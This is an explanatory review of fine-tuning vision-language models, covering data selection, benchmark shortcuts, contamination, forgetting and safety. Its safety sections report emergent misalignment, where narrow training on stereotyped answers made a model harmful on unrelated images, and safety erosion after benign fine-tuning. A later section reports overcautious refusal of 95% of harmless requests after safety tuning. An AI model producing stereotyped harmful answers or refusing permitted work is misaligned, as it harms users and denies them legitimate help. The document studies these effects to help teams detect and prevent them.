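Large instruction mixtures also contain a lot of repetition. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on random samples of its 665,000 SFT examples. With half the examples, the model kept more than 98% of its performance. Scores on three benchmarks didn't fall, and results stayed steady down to 30% of the data. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing up to 75% of the data, which leaves about 166,000 examples, does no significant harm. Several datasets in the mixture contain questions about the same COCO photographs, so a random cut removes many near-repeats. The full mixture still gave the best overall result. If the smaller runs also lasted one epoch, they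 had fewer updates, and part of the small loss may come from shorter training.

### Choosing which examples to keep

If a random sample works this well, a carefully chosen one might do better than the full dataset. *Concepts or Skills?* (2025) describes several ways to choose. COINCIDE groups similar examples, then samples from each group according to how well training on that group transfers to the others. ICONS selects examples whose effect on the weights resembles that of a validation set. PreSel picks the images first, so it only needs to generate instructions for those.

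*DICS* (2026) scores each example on whether the instruction fits the image and whether the response fits the instruction, then balances high scores against variety. Training on a selected 25% of the LLaVA-1.5 mixture gave better results than training on the full set. Random samples of about that size already come close, so a small improvement is enough to pass the full set. In a larger test, training on data selected from six million examples gave 94.52% of the performance of InternVL3-8B-Instruct, with less than a quarter of that model's reported training data.

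Another approach is to keep only the examples for which the model needs the image. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) compares three versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, each trained on 70% of the data. The first used a random sample, the second used the examples that depended most on the image, and the third also selected individual answer tokens on the same basis.

| Training data | MM-Vet | MMBench | DocVQA | Captions with invented objects |
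|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 70% | 27.3 | 56.0 | 21.4 | 53.1% |
| Most image-dependent 70% | 32.3 | 57.6 | 22.1 | 52.1% |
| The same, with token selection | 32.7 | 66.3 | 22.5 | 47.0% |

Example selection produced nearly all of the gain on MM-Vet, while token selection produced most of the improvement on MMBench and in the rate of invented objects. Token selection concentrates the loss on words that depend on the image, such as "bus" in the caption "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building", rather than on words like "to", which can be predicted from "next". This trains the model more strongly to use the image.

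The model trained on the random sample scores 56.0 on MMBench, well below the 64.3 that Liu and colleagues report for the full model, even though they found that removing half the data did not lower the score. The two groups probably trained or scored their models differently, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

Strict filtering can also make a model worse. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combined more than 200 public sources into 24 million SFT examples and used two models to rate every question and answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as whether the question needs the image. Keeping a broad mixture worked better than filtering aggressively by these ratings. Mathematics examples scored lower on all four qualities, so a high cut-off would have removed many of them and probably weakened the model at mathematics. This is consistent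 with *DICS*, which tries to preserve variety while it filters. A reasonable approach is to remove poor examples within each category and keep every category the model will need.

Models trained on FineVision scored 11.4% to 38.4% higher on average than those trained on three earlier open collections. The collections differ in size, sources and cleaning, so these figures don't show what caused the gain. In a narrower test, merging separate questions about one image into a conversation, as LLaVA-1.5 does to save computation, didn't improve performance.

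### Captions as extra training text

A caption can serve as extra input for a question-answering model. In *Enhancing Scientific Visual Question Answering via Vision-Caption aware Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kapuriya, Hira and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini-Pro to caption the images in ScienceQA, corrected the captions by hand, and placed each caption before its question.

| Model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with captions |
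|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82.70 | 88.55 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.48 | 88.05 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 86.12 | 89.19 |
| InternVL2, 3.8B | 94.05 | 92.76 |
| InternVL2-8B | 95.39 | 94.00 |

The models also received captions at test time. The gain for the LLaVA models therefore doesn't show that training improved their use of images, since a stronger model and human editors had already put the image's content into words. The InternVL2 models could read the diagrams well enough without captions and did slightly worse with them. A strong captioner may help a weak model, but a team would have to run the captioner for every question.

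Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, added model-written captions to the prompts of only 25% or 50% of the training examples. They wanted to teach models to check the text and the image against each other. On HallusionBench, a test with misleading pictures and questions, the changes relative to SFT without added captions were:

| Models | Examples with captions | Accuracy | Errors from the image | Errors from the text | Mixed errors |
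|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM, three sizes | 25% | +2.7% | −23.6% | +9.5% | +30.3% |
| SmolVLM, three sizes | 50% | +4.0% | −38.3% | +15.2% | +42.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, two sizes | 25% | +2.4% | −34.4% | +2.9% | +23.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, two sizes | 50% | +2.5% | −6.5% | −6.8% | +4.8% |

The captions reduced errors from misreading the image, but other errors replaced many of them, so accuracy rose only a little. Results on general benchmarks were erratic. The eight-billion-parameter model scored 43.0 on TextVQA without captions, 27.2 when 25% of the examples had them, and 42.6 when 50% did. Differences between individual runs may be responsible, since it is hard to see why adding more captions would reverse the drop. In a separate experiment on detecting hateful memes, the model became much less robust to corrupted input when every example had a caption.

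A model can also generate its own training answers. In *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment*, Deria, Dukre and colleagues (2025) used a LLaVA model to generate descriptions for 23,240 image-prompt pairs, then fine-tuned the same model on them. Fine-tuning on descriptions generated with plain decoding slightly lowered the average score, because the model was learning to repeat what it already did, including its mistakes.

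The results improved when the team generated many candidate descriptions and trained on the best. Their method, ViMaR, uses a second model to predict how well each description matches the image, then rewrites weak passages and adds missing details. SFT on these descriptions reduced the share of captions with invented objects from 32.4% to 20.8%, whereas SFT on descriptions from plain decoding had raised it to 33.2%. This is better evidence of improved accuracy than a rise in CIDEr, because a model can raise CIDEr by copying the style of the reference captions without inventing fewer objects.

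The paper reports an average improvement of 15.87%, but that figure includes four hallucination measures with large relative changes. The average gain on the seven general benchmarks was about 3.8 points. Model-written captions seem to be useful because the selection step adds information about which descriptions fit the picture.

### Examples aimed at known weaknesses

Extra data should help most where the model is weak. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, built a system called AuditDM to find these weaknesses. They trained one VLM, the auditor, to write questions and request changes to images so that the target model would disagree with a group of other models. They treated an answer as correct when the group agreed on it. In a test on PaliGemma 2, 91.1% of the trained auditor's attempts exposed a real error, compared with 21.4% for the same system without training.

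For each task, the team generated one new example for every original training example, filtered the new ones, and fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2 on the mixture:

| Task | Original data | With targeted examples |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 54.0 | 63.8 |
| AI2D, questions about diagrams | 76.0 | 85.3 |
| OKVQA | 64.1 | 69.2 |
| DocVQA | 73.6 | 77.5 |
| GQA | 68.1 | 71.1 |
| VQAv2 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
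| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 143.4 | 145.1 |

On AI2D the small model outscored the 28-billion-parameter version, which scored 84.6 with the original data. COCO captions improved much less. The model already had more than half a million human captions to learn from, and better answers to hard questions don't necessarily make its captions more typical.

Targeting may not explain all of the improvement. The new examples made the training set up to twice as large, and their answers came from a group that included other PaliGemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, so the small model could also have learned from larger ones. A fairer control would add the same number of ordinary questions with answers from the same group.

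The type of new example also mattered. In a separate test with smaller images, new questions raised the AI2D score from 74.7 to 78.2 and edited images raised it to 76.3, but fully generated images lowered it, probably because the image generator draws diagrams badly. The method also takes a lot of compute. Generating the data for another model, Gemma3-4B, took about five days on eight H100 GPUs (960 GPU-hours). A small team could get some of the benefit by collecting its model's mistakes on validation images and writing similar training questions by hand.

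### Questions that don't need the image

AI2D also illustrates a problem with measuring these gains. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, gave five models the questions from 18 popular benchmarks without the images. The models answered 66.7% of AI2D's questions correctly, and 51.2% of those in MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. Some questions or answer options reveal the answer, while others require only facts the language model has already learned.

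Yuan and colleagues removed all 9,465 of the 23,250 questions that the models could usually answer without the image. The cut-off was 50% accuracy, or 80% for yes/no questions. They then removed questions that nearly all models answered correctly and those with faulty answers or ambiguous wording. On the remaining 7,262 questions, average scores were 20.3% lower, but 27 models ranked in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.98). The old benchmarks can therefore still show which of two models is generally better, but they are less reliable for showing whether SFT improved a model's use of images, because SFT can also teach it which answers are likely.

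Poorly designed answer options can let a model answer every question without seeing the image. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B answered all the volume questions correctly without the images when the multiple-choice options followed a fixed layout. On other tasks in the study, its accuracy fell by up to 60 percentage points without the images, so the model did need them when it had no such shortcut.

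In datasets that teach models to decline unanswerable questions, the wording can also reveal which questions are unanswerable. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, given only the text, could separate answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly in one existing test set and almost perfectly in another. The creators of those sets had removed the correct option or used standard templates, which left recognisable wording. A model fine-tuned on such data could learn to decline certain phrasings without checking the image.

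More careful design largely avoids these shortcuts. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored only 1% to 9% without the images. In a similar check in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 tasks three times each without the images or videos. It passed 67 at least once but only four all three times. Many of the single passes were lucky guesses, some with invented visual evidence, so repeated attempts help distinguish guessing from questions that can be answered from the text alone.

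A team can run the same check on its own task by testing the model before and after SFT, each time with and without the images. If accuracy rises from 70% to 78% with the images and from 40% to 47% without them, the model has probably learned mostly which answers are likely. If accuracy rises only with the images, that is much better evidence that the model uses them more effectively.

### Test images in the training data

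A test score can also be too high because the model has already trained on the test images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that the training and test parts of every dataset it examined share images. This overlap matters most for captioning, since the training caption describes the test image. In question answering, a repeated image helps the model less if the question is new.

Beyer and colleagues removed near-copies of their test images from PaliGemma's joint training data, so the model can't have memorised those pictures during that stage. This makes their results with few examples more convincing.

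Wiedmann and colleagues searched FineVision for images from 66 benchmarks. They used a copy-detection network to turn each image into a vector, and flagged pairs with a similarity of at least 0.95. They left the flagged images in the released collection because a close match doesn't prove that an image is a copy. Anyone who trains on FineVision and reports benchmark scores therefore needs to filter it first, and the team has published the code and test-image vectors for doing so.

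A finished model whose training data aren't public is harder to check. Xu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, examined four open VLMs on three medical benchmarks that had been free to download for years. One method tests whether a model assigns the examples a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one, which would suggest that it had trained on the published file. Another searches a large public collection of medical figures for images similar to those in the benchmarks. Both methods remained informative when Xu added controls, but other detectors failed. The image search could show only that the benchmarks and the collection shared sources, not that particular images were duplicates. For a private task, testing on photographs taken after the model's release is simpler.

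## Before-and-after tests of what fine-tuning damages

A model can get better at its target task while getting worse at others, and a team that measures only the target task won't notice. Researchers therefore test abilities that the training examples don't cover before and after SFT, using the same prompts and scoring. They call a large loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

A lower score after SFT can mean that the model has lost an ability, or that it still has the ability but now gives the wrong kind of answer. Suppose a team trains a model only to name the colours of vehicles, and the model then answers "yellow" when someone asks how many windows a bus has. It may still be able to count them. A few examples of other tasks might correct this habit, but the team would have to teach a lost ability again.

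### The case that forgetting is serious

*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B after training it only on recordings of robot movements. Its score on POPE, a test with yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. The paper concludes that the training overwrote the features the model needs for visual questions. But random guessing would score about 50%, so a score near zero more likely means that the model had stopped giving usable yes/no answers, and it doesn't show how much the model could still recognise.

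Fine-tuning on one kind of medical data can also damage performance on another. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune a Qwen model on Harvard-FairVLMed, a medical dataset, and then on PathVQA, which asks about pathology images. Performance on the first dataset dropped by more than 50%, compared with 5% for the paper's own method, a more elaborate form of LoRA.

Damage can also appear during a single training run. *Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning* (2026) follows two InternVL models through SFT on visual instruction data. Their average benchmark scores rose at first and then became unstable, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

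All three papers propose a new method and use ordinary fine-tuning as the baseline, so the researchers had little reason to search for the baseline's best settings. The results therefore show that forgetting can happen, but not that it has to.

Many researchers nevertheless treat forgetting as well established. *Curvature-Guided Mixing for MLLM Adaptation* (2026) calls it "a well-documented phenomenon" and notes that remedies developed for text models have had limited success on VLMs. But some of the earlier evidence is narrow. *LLaVAFlow* (2026) points out that EMT, a study of forgetting in LLaVA and InstructBLIP, measured only image classification. According to *Model-Dowser* (2026), researchers have typically tested remedies designed for VLMs only when fine-tuning the last layers of the language model.

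### A test with familiar and new images and questions

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* that ordinary fine-tuning with better settings avoids most of the damage. (MLLM, for multimodal large language model, is another name for a VLM.) They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to identify the objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, by choosing from four options. To make the wrong options plausible, they used CLIP to find the five incorrect labels that best matched each image and picked three of them at random. One pass through the data took about 80,000 updates.

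They then tested the model on four combinations of images and questions:

| | Images like those in training | New kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| The training question | ImageNet validation images, ImageNetV2 | Flowers, cars and other objects |
| New questions | ImageWikiQA, which asks for facts about the pictured object | MMMU and VMCBench, two broad benchmarks |

This design can show whether a model has trouble with unfamiliar pictures, unfamiliar questions or both. The results below come from separate runs that trained different parts of the model. Changes are in percentage points relative to the model before fine-tuning.

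| Part trained | Method and learning rate | Target accuracy | Training question, new images | New questions, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Full, 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.56% | −16.56 | −33.64 |
| Language model | Full, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 91.37% | +1.06 | −1.51 |
| Language model | LoRA, 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 91.08% | +0.46 | −2.97 |
| Vision encoder | Full, 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.08% | −9.90 | −2.76 |
| Vision encoder | Full, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 90.96% | −1.36 | +0.49 |
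| Connector | Full, 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 89.68% | −0.64 | −0.26 |
| Connector | Full, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 86.86% | +0.26 | +0.05 |

The paper labels the first column of changes as new questions about familiar images, which is almost certainly a mistake. For full fine-tuning of the language model at 1 × 10⁻⁶, that column shows a gain of 1.06 points, but the paper's text gives a fall of 10.40 points on such questions. The gain matches one in another of the paper's tables, where accuracy on the training question with new images rises from 86.80% to 87.87%. The table above uses the corrected label.

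When the team trained the language model, raising the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ added only 0.19 points to target accuracy. But accuracy on new questions about new images fell from 61.82% to 28.18%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Choosing between the models by target accuracy alone would have favored the far more damaged one.

The higher learning rate is the usual one for full fine-tuning, but most outside teams run far fewer than 80,000 updates. A shorter run at the same rate would probably do less damage.

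*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* also finds that forgetting depends heavily on the learning rate. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL to classify small pictures at high learning rates improved accuracy on that task but caused severe forgetting elsewhere. In a separate test, the researchers retrained the vision encoder from a Qwen2-VL model they had fine-tuned on spatial reasoning. It still performed worse than the original encoder, which is another reason to give the encoder a low learning rate or freeze it.

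### How far the result extends

Li and colleagues repeated the low-rate run with other models and other kinds of image:

| Model | Training images | Target accuracy, before and after | New questions, new images, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ImageNet | 83.20 → 92.66 | 62.57 → 62.62 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ImageNet | 65.53 → 91.43 | 41.45 → 37.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Blood cells under a microscope | 18.15 → 84.34 | 61.82 → 61.19 |
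| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Surgical instruments | 25.61 → 51.33 | 61.82 → 61.56 |

On the blood-cell task, the model started near 17%, the score expected from guessing among six options, so it learned an almost entirely new skill with little damage to its general scores. LLaVA-1.5, the oldest model, lost the most.

Li and colleagues conclude that a model can keep its other abilities without losing accuracy on the target task. This was true of their classification tasks, but a low learning rate can hurt target performance on other tasks. For example, the largest PaliGemma 2 model scored best on captions for scientific figures at the highest learning rate its developers tried.

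The tests also match the training format unusually closely, since the target task and all the main benchmarks use multiple-choice questions with prompts that ask for a single letter. The model therefore has less opportunity to learn an answer format that hurts its scores. In one extra run, the team trained on PathVQA's open-ended questions for 80,000 updates. Accuracy fell from 48.44% to 45.00% on MMMU and from 75.20% to 74.20% on VMCBench. These small losses are encouraging, but they don't show whether the model could still write a good caption or a detailed answer.

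### Familiar pictures, new questions

Even with the low learning rate, accuracy fell clearly on one test, ImageWikiQA, from 53.35% to 42.95%. This test uses ImageNet pictures but asks about things like a species' habitat. The model did worse on new questions about the kind of picture it had trained on than on new questions about other pictures.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to name the object regardless of the question. To test this, they replaced one wrong option in each question with the object's correct name. A question about where a bird lives might then offer three places and the bird's name, which matches the picture but doesn't answer the question.

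| | Ordinary options | With the object's name as a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.25% | 42.05% |
| After fine-tuning | 42.95% | 5.55% |

Including the object's name among the answer options sometimes misled the original model and usually misled the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model's accuracy of 5.55% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have been consistently choosing a wrong option. This is strong evidence that it was ignoring the question, but it doesn't prove that ignoring the question caused the whole ten-point loss on the ordinary version, where the object's name isn't an option.

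Such a habit is likely because every training example asked for the object's name, so the model could reach a low loss without using the question. A captioning dataset in which every prompt is "caption en" creates the same risk.

### Mixing in general data

If the habit comes from always asking the same question, more varied questions should prevent it. Li and colleagues replaced half of the ImageNet examples with other data and kept the number of updates at 80,000. They also trained on the reduced amount of ImageNet data alone, to check whether any benefit came just from training less on ImageNet.

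Adding flower pictures with the same kind of classification question helped only slightly. Questions that require reading text in images helped more, and the LLaVA-1.5 instruction mixture helped most. When half the training examples came from that mixture, target accuracy stayed within about one point of the result from training on ImageNet alone, and accuracy on ImageWikiQA rose markedly. Increasing the share to 70% brought no further gain.

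The mixture doesn't have to contain ImageNet pictures, so a team can use a public instruction set even when its own images are unusual. The LLaVA-1.5 data includes questions that require outside knowledge, so some of the improvement may come from practice on similar questions as well as from preserving what the model could already do. The paper recommends "a small amount" of general data in its introduction, but general data made up half of the training set.

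Mixing in general data doesn't always work. *TwinBrainVLA* reports that training on equal amounts of robot data and general visual questions failed to prevent the loss of general abilities. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes mixing as the most common effective strategy in robotics, but says that finding a good ratio takes many training runs and real-world tests. The balance may be harder to find in robotics because robot commands differ much more from ordinary answers than image labels do. For captioning and question answering, a reasonable first attempt is to add 10% to 50% general data and check both the target score and the model's answers to new questions about familiar images.

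### Training on several tasks in turn

Teams often fine-tune a model again for a new task. Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on remote sensing, medicine, driving, science and finance, in that order, without reusing examples from earlier tasks. The table shows accuracy on all five tasks after training on the last one. The ordinary LoRA figures come from the benchmark's creators.

| | Remote sensing | Medicine | Driving | Science | Finance |
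|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.29 | 28.28 | 15.59 | 35.55 | 62.56 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 26.75 | 25.76 | 0.79 | 18.69 | 70.44 |
| New LoRA for each task, merged afterwards | 77.20 | 58.97 | 51.43 | 47.44 | 90.24 |
| Full fine-tuning at 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 79.10 | 61.22 | 52.36 | 50.52 | 91.29 |

Ordinary LoRA scored 80.72% on remote sensing right after training on it, then lost nearly all of that ability. Li and colleagues merged each correction into the weights before starting a new one, and their model scored 77.59% right after the first task and 77.20% at the end. The comparison doesn't explain why two such similar methods gave such different results.

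In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Janus-Pro-7B, a model that can both answer questions about images and generate images. They chose tasks the model did badly, such as writing Welsh. After a single run, they found no loss on four public benchmarks. But after three runs in a row, the model had lost the ability it learned in the second, and its perplexity on general text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, was ten to a hundred times that of the original model.

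A test that finds no damage after one run is therefore weak evidence that the next run will be harmless. Newly learned skills may also be easier to lose than the model's general abilities. Training on PathVQA did little harm to general benchmark scores in Li and colleagues' experiment, but in *Sparse Spectral LoRA* it removed much of what the model had just learned from another medical dataset. The methods differ too much to prove that new skills are more fragile, but a team should test the model on earlier specialist tasks as well as general benchmarks. If the team still has the old examples, it can also retrain the original model on all the tasks together.

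### Following instructions about the form of an answer

Visual instruction tuning, which is meant to teach a model to follow instructions, can weaken some of the language model's existing ability to do so. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) built VLMs on the LLaVA-1.5 design with two language models, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained these VLMs on the original LLaVA examples, which contain no explicit instructions about the form of the answer.

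The test used nine text-only classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. In the first version, the model answered with the natural labels, "positive" and "negative". The second version used arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", and the third reversed the natural labels, so the correct response to a positive review was "negative". A model that relies on its usual associations can do well on the first version but not the third.

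The score, F1, combines the share of the model's words that belong to the correct label (precision) with the share of the label's words that appear in the answer (recall). If the label is "positive" and the model writes "the movie review is positive", the software drops "the" and compares the other four words:

precision = 1/4, recall = 1/1, F1 = 2 · (1/4 · 1) / (1/4 + 1) = 0.4

F1 fell after training on the LLaVA examples. In one of the paper's samples, the original Llama 2 model correctly outputs only "positive", while the VLM built from it puts the word in a full sentence. The VLM still classifies the review correctly but no longer follows the instruction to output only the label.

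Shiono and colleagues then created 5,000 examples with explicit format instructions and added them to the LLaVA data, where they made up about 3% of the total. This improved F1 with both language models. With Llama 2, recall also rose from 49.9% to 59.8%, so the model included the correct label more often as well as writing less around it. With Llama 3.1, recall rose only from 66.9% to 67.4%, which suggests that most of that model's improvement came from shorter answers.

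The added examples did little harm to general image understanding. On a small test of 60 questions about varied pictures, the score fell from 50.4 to 49.4 with Llama 2 and rose from 45.4 to 49.0 with Llama 3.1. The remedy resembles the format sentence in LLaVA-1.5. A broad benchmark may not show that a model has become worse at producing a fixed form, such as one label or a caption of a certain length, so a team that needs this ability should test it directly.

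### Safety after training on harmful examples

Later SFT can also weaken the training that teaches released models to refuse dangerous requests and avoid abusive or prejudiced answers. Researchers found that fine-tuning a text model on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated topics. They call this emergent misalignment.

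Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, tested whether it also happens in a VLM. They collected about 1,800 photographs of faces with questions and racially stereotyped answers, and fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on 1,500 of these examples. They applied LoRA to both the vision and language parts of the model and trained for one epoch (375 updates with a batch size of four) at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

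They then asked the model 250 general questions about COCO photographs and gave it 150 text-only prompts. The model generated three responses to each, and another VLM rated every response from 0 (no problem) to 100 (extreme harm). The score is the average of the worst rating for each question.

| Model | Questions with images | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.37 | – |
| LoRA rank 8 | 39.12 | 1.19 |
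| LoRA rank 128 | 70.71 | 41.19 |
| LoRA rank 256 | 71.38 | – |

The rank-8 model looked safe on text and clearly unsafe on images, so a text-only safety test would have missed the problem. However, the text and image sets contain different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of adding an image to the same prompt. The training examples all had images, which may also explain why the bad behaviour appeared on images first.

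Higher ranks did more damage. The multiplier on the correction was the same at every rank, so it can't explain the increase. Gulati and Raval also report that a training set with only 10% harmful examples raised the score to 39.12. The paper prints the same score and margin of error for rank 8 with entirely harmful data, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

The scores reflect inaccuracy as well as harm, because the judging model is instructed to count misdescriptions of the image as misalignment and to choose the higher score when in doubt. One response that described a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture received 95. The original model scored only 1.37 under the same rules, so the change is real, but some of it may be a loss of accuracy rather than an increase in harmful behaviour.

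Gulati and Raval tried two repairs on the rank-128 model. Fine-tuning it on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated area lowered the score from 70.71 to 40.79. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged. It computes the average difference between the internal vectors of the fine-tuned and original models, then subtracts a multiple of that difference during text generation. The best version lowered the score to 50.36, but the same strength in a different layer lowered it only to 69.09.

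Neither repair came close to the original score, so a team that still has the original weights is better off retraining from them on clean data than repairing the damaged model. The experiment covers only one small model, so the exact scores may not carry over to others.

### Safety after training on harmless examples

Many more teams would be affected if harmless examples could do similar damage. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models that don't process images, but it suggests risks that VLM developers should test for.

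In audio models, the safety damage from fine-tuning on harmless examples depends greatly on which examples are chosen. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three models on ordinary spoken questions and answers. Before training, Kimi-Audio gave harmful responses to 4.62% of harmful requests. Training on a random quarter of one dataset raised this to 5.38%, but training on the quarter whose wording was closest in meaning to harmful requests raised it to 87.12%. The audio encoders stayed frozen, so the change must have come from the rest of the model. A safety instruction in the text prompt brought the rate back to nearly zero.

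Roh and colleagues found that the models still recognised harmful content internally but no longer refused it. In text models, they say, fine-tuning overwrites both abilities. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) disputes the claim about text models. Its tests on 138 fine-tuned text models, with up to 32 billion parameters, show that harmful requests remain recognisable in a model's internal vectors even when the model refuses less often. As with the ImageNet model that always named the object, fine-tuning seems to have changed how these models use an ability without removing it.

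Experiments on text models also suggest which harmless examples are risky to train on. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) inserted alarming keywords into harmless requests so that the model would refuse them, then trained it to give the original harmless answers. When four keywords were always at the end of the prompt, the model initially refused 94% of these requests, and after training it complied with only 5% of truly harmful ones. When the same keywords were scattered through the prompt, the model initially refused 91%, but after training it complied with 69% of truly harmful requests.

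Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily the model can learn a narrow rule. If the keywords are always in the same place, the model can learn to ignore them there, but if they are scattered, it has to become less inclined to refuse in general. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large. Ordinary harmless data caused only modest damage in their tests.

The same thing could happen to a VLM if a team trains it to describe medical photographs or identify objects that it often refuses to discuss, though these experiments don't test that case. Before SFT, the team can count how often the model refuses the training prompts. If it refuses many of them, the team has reason to test safety carefully afterwards, even if every training example is harmless.

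One remedy is to treat safety as another ability that the model might forget. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared several ways of doing this in text models. The best kept a store of harmful prompts together with z, the scores that the safe model gave to possible next tokens, and added a penalty when the new model's scores, f(x), moved away from them:

loss = loss on the new task + λ · ‖f(x) − z‖²

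The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Across three tasks and three model families, the penalty reduced harmful responses compared with ordinary fine-tuning, without reducing performance on the new task. It works much like mixing in general data, except that it preserves the old model's probabilities as well as its answers.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested safety training directly in VLMs. Before fine-tuning, the models refused 78.0% of harmful requests in one set when the requests were ordinary questions, but only 9.7% when the models had to locate something in the image. Fine-tuning raised these rates to 92.9% and 96.5%. A safety test should therefore include every form of output that users can request.

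Too much safety training creates the opposite problem, where the model refuses harmless requests. The paper cites results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which refused 21.0% of the harmless requests in one benchmark before safety tuning and 95.0% after training on a dataset called VLGuard. A team that measures only how often its model refuses harmful requests could mistake such a model for a success.

### Invented details

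Ordinary SFT can also teach a model to describe things that aren't in the picture, because the loss doesn't measure whether an answer is true. If a caption for the bus photograph mentions a driver hidden behind reflections, the model learns to mention drivers it can't see.

Machine-written datasets contain many questions and answers that conflict with the image. Shiono and colleagues found such conflicts in 5 of the 100 examples they checked from their own dataset. One question asked about two horses pulling a carriage, but the image had no carriage. Training on that example teaches a model to accept a false assumption in the question.

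SFT can also reduce hallucination, as it did when Deria and colleagues trained a model on carefully selected descriptions. The accuracy of the examples therefore seems to matter more than fine-tuning itself.

POPE and caption tests can reveal different problems. A model may correctly answer "no" when asked whether a photograph contains a dog, yet add a dog to its caption of a similar scene. A captioning team should therefore test the model with questions about absent objects and also count the invented objects in its captions.

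## Comparisons with prompting, text-only tuning and reinforcement learning

SFT on image examples takes data and computing power, so a team should first consider whether prompting a stronger model, tuning its own model on text alone, or using reinforcement learning would work as well. Prompting takes the least preparation, so it is the natural baseline.

### Prompting a strong model

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with prompting for extracting the payee, amount, date and bank from synthetic images of bank checks. They fine-tuned open models on 2,998 checks and tested all the models on 750 others.

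| Model | F1, all fields | Checks with every field correct | F1, date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 0.921 | 50.7% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 0.985 | 88.9% | 0.960 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.928 | 41.7% | 0.772 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.909 | 45.4% | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 0.857 | 14.8% | 0.468 |

The prompted models could read the dates well enough. Claude found 99% of the correct dates, but it also returned 686 wrong ones because it listed everything on the check that looked like a date. Five changes to GPT-4.1's prompt, including a format instruction and some examples, raised its date accuracy only from about 79% to 81%. However, none of the listed changes explicitly told the model to return a single date, so a better prompt might have closed more of the gap.

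A second test used insurance forms with 36 fields. The fine-tuned Qwen models beat GPT-4.1 by 15.9 points, but nearly all of the gap came from nine checkbox fields. On ordinary text fields, the fine-tuned models and GPT-4.1 were within a point of each other. Prompting can also be enough for documents. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) reports excellent results from well-designed prompts without fine-tuning, although its models received the invoices as text.

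The models fine-tuned to read checks had also learned quirks of their training data, in which every check was from 2024. Patel and colleagues tested the three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 400 Indian-style checks from another dataset, and it gave the date 06/05/2024 for all of them. Its F1 fell from 0.983 to 0.593. They didn't run the prompted models on these checks, so the test doesn't show which approach works better on a new layout.

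The commercial models in that study date from 2025, and newer ones can be far better. On VisRO, a visual test in *AdaLoop* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon scored 86.1% and GPT-6 Astra 82.2% with prompting alone, while the untuned Qwen2.5-VL, PaliGemma 2 and LLaVA-1.5 scored between 10% and 13%. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62.8% and Grok 4.6 only 29.2%, so a team should try more than one model before giving up on prompting. The large models' scores cover a tenth of the questions, and their average answer length ranged from about 3,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra to 31,000 for Claude Opus 5.5. For a team with millions of images, a small fine-tuned model that answers in a few tokens could be much cheaper to run.

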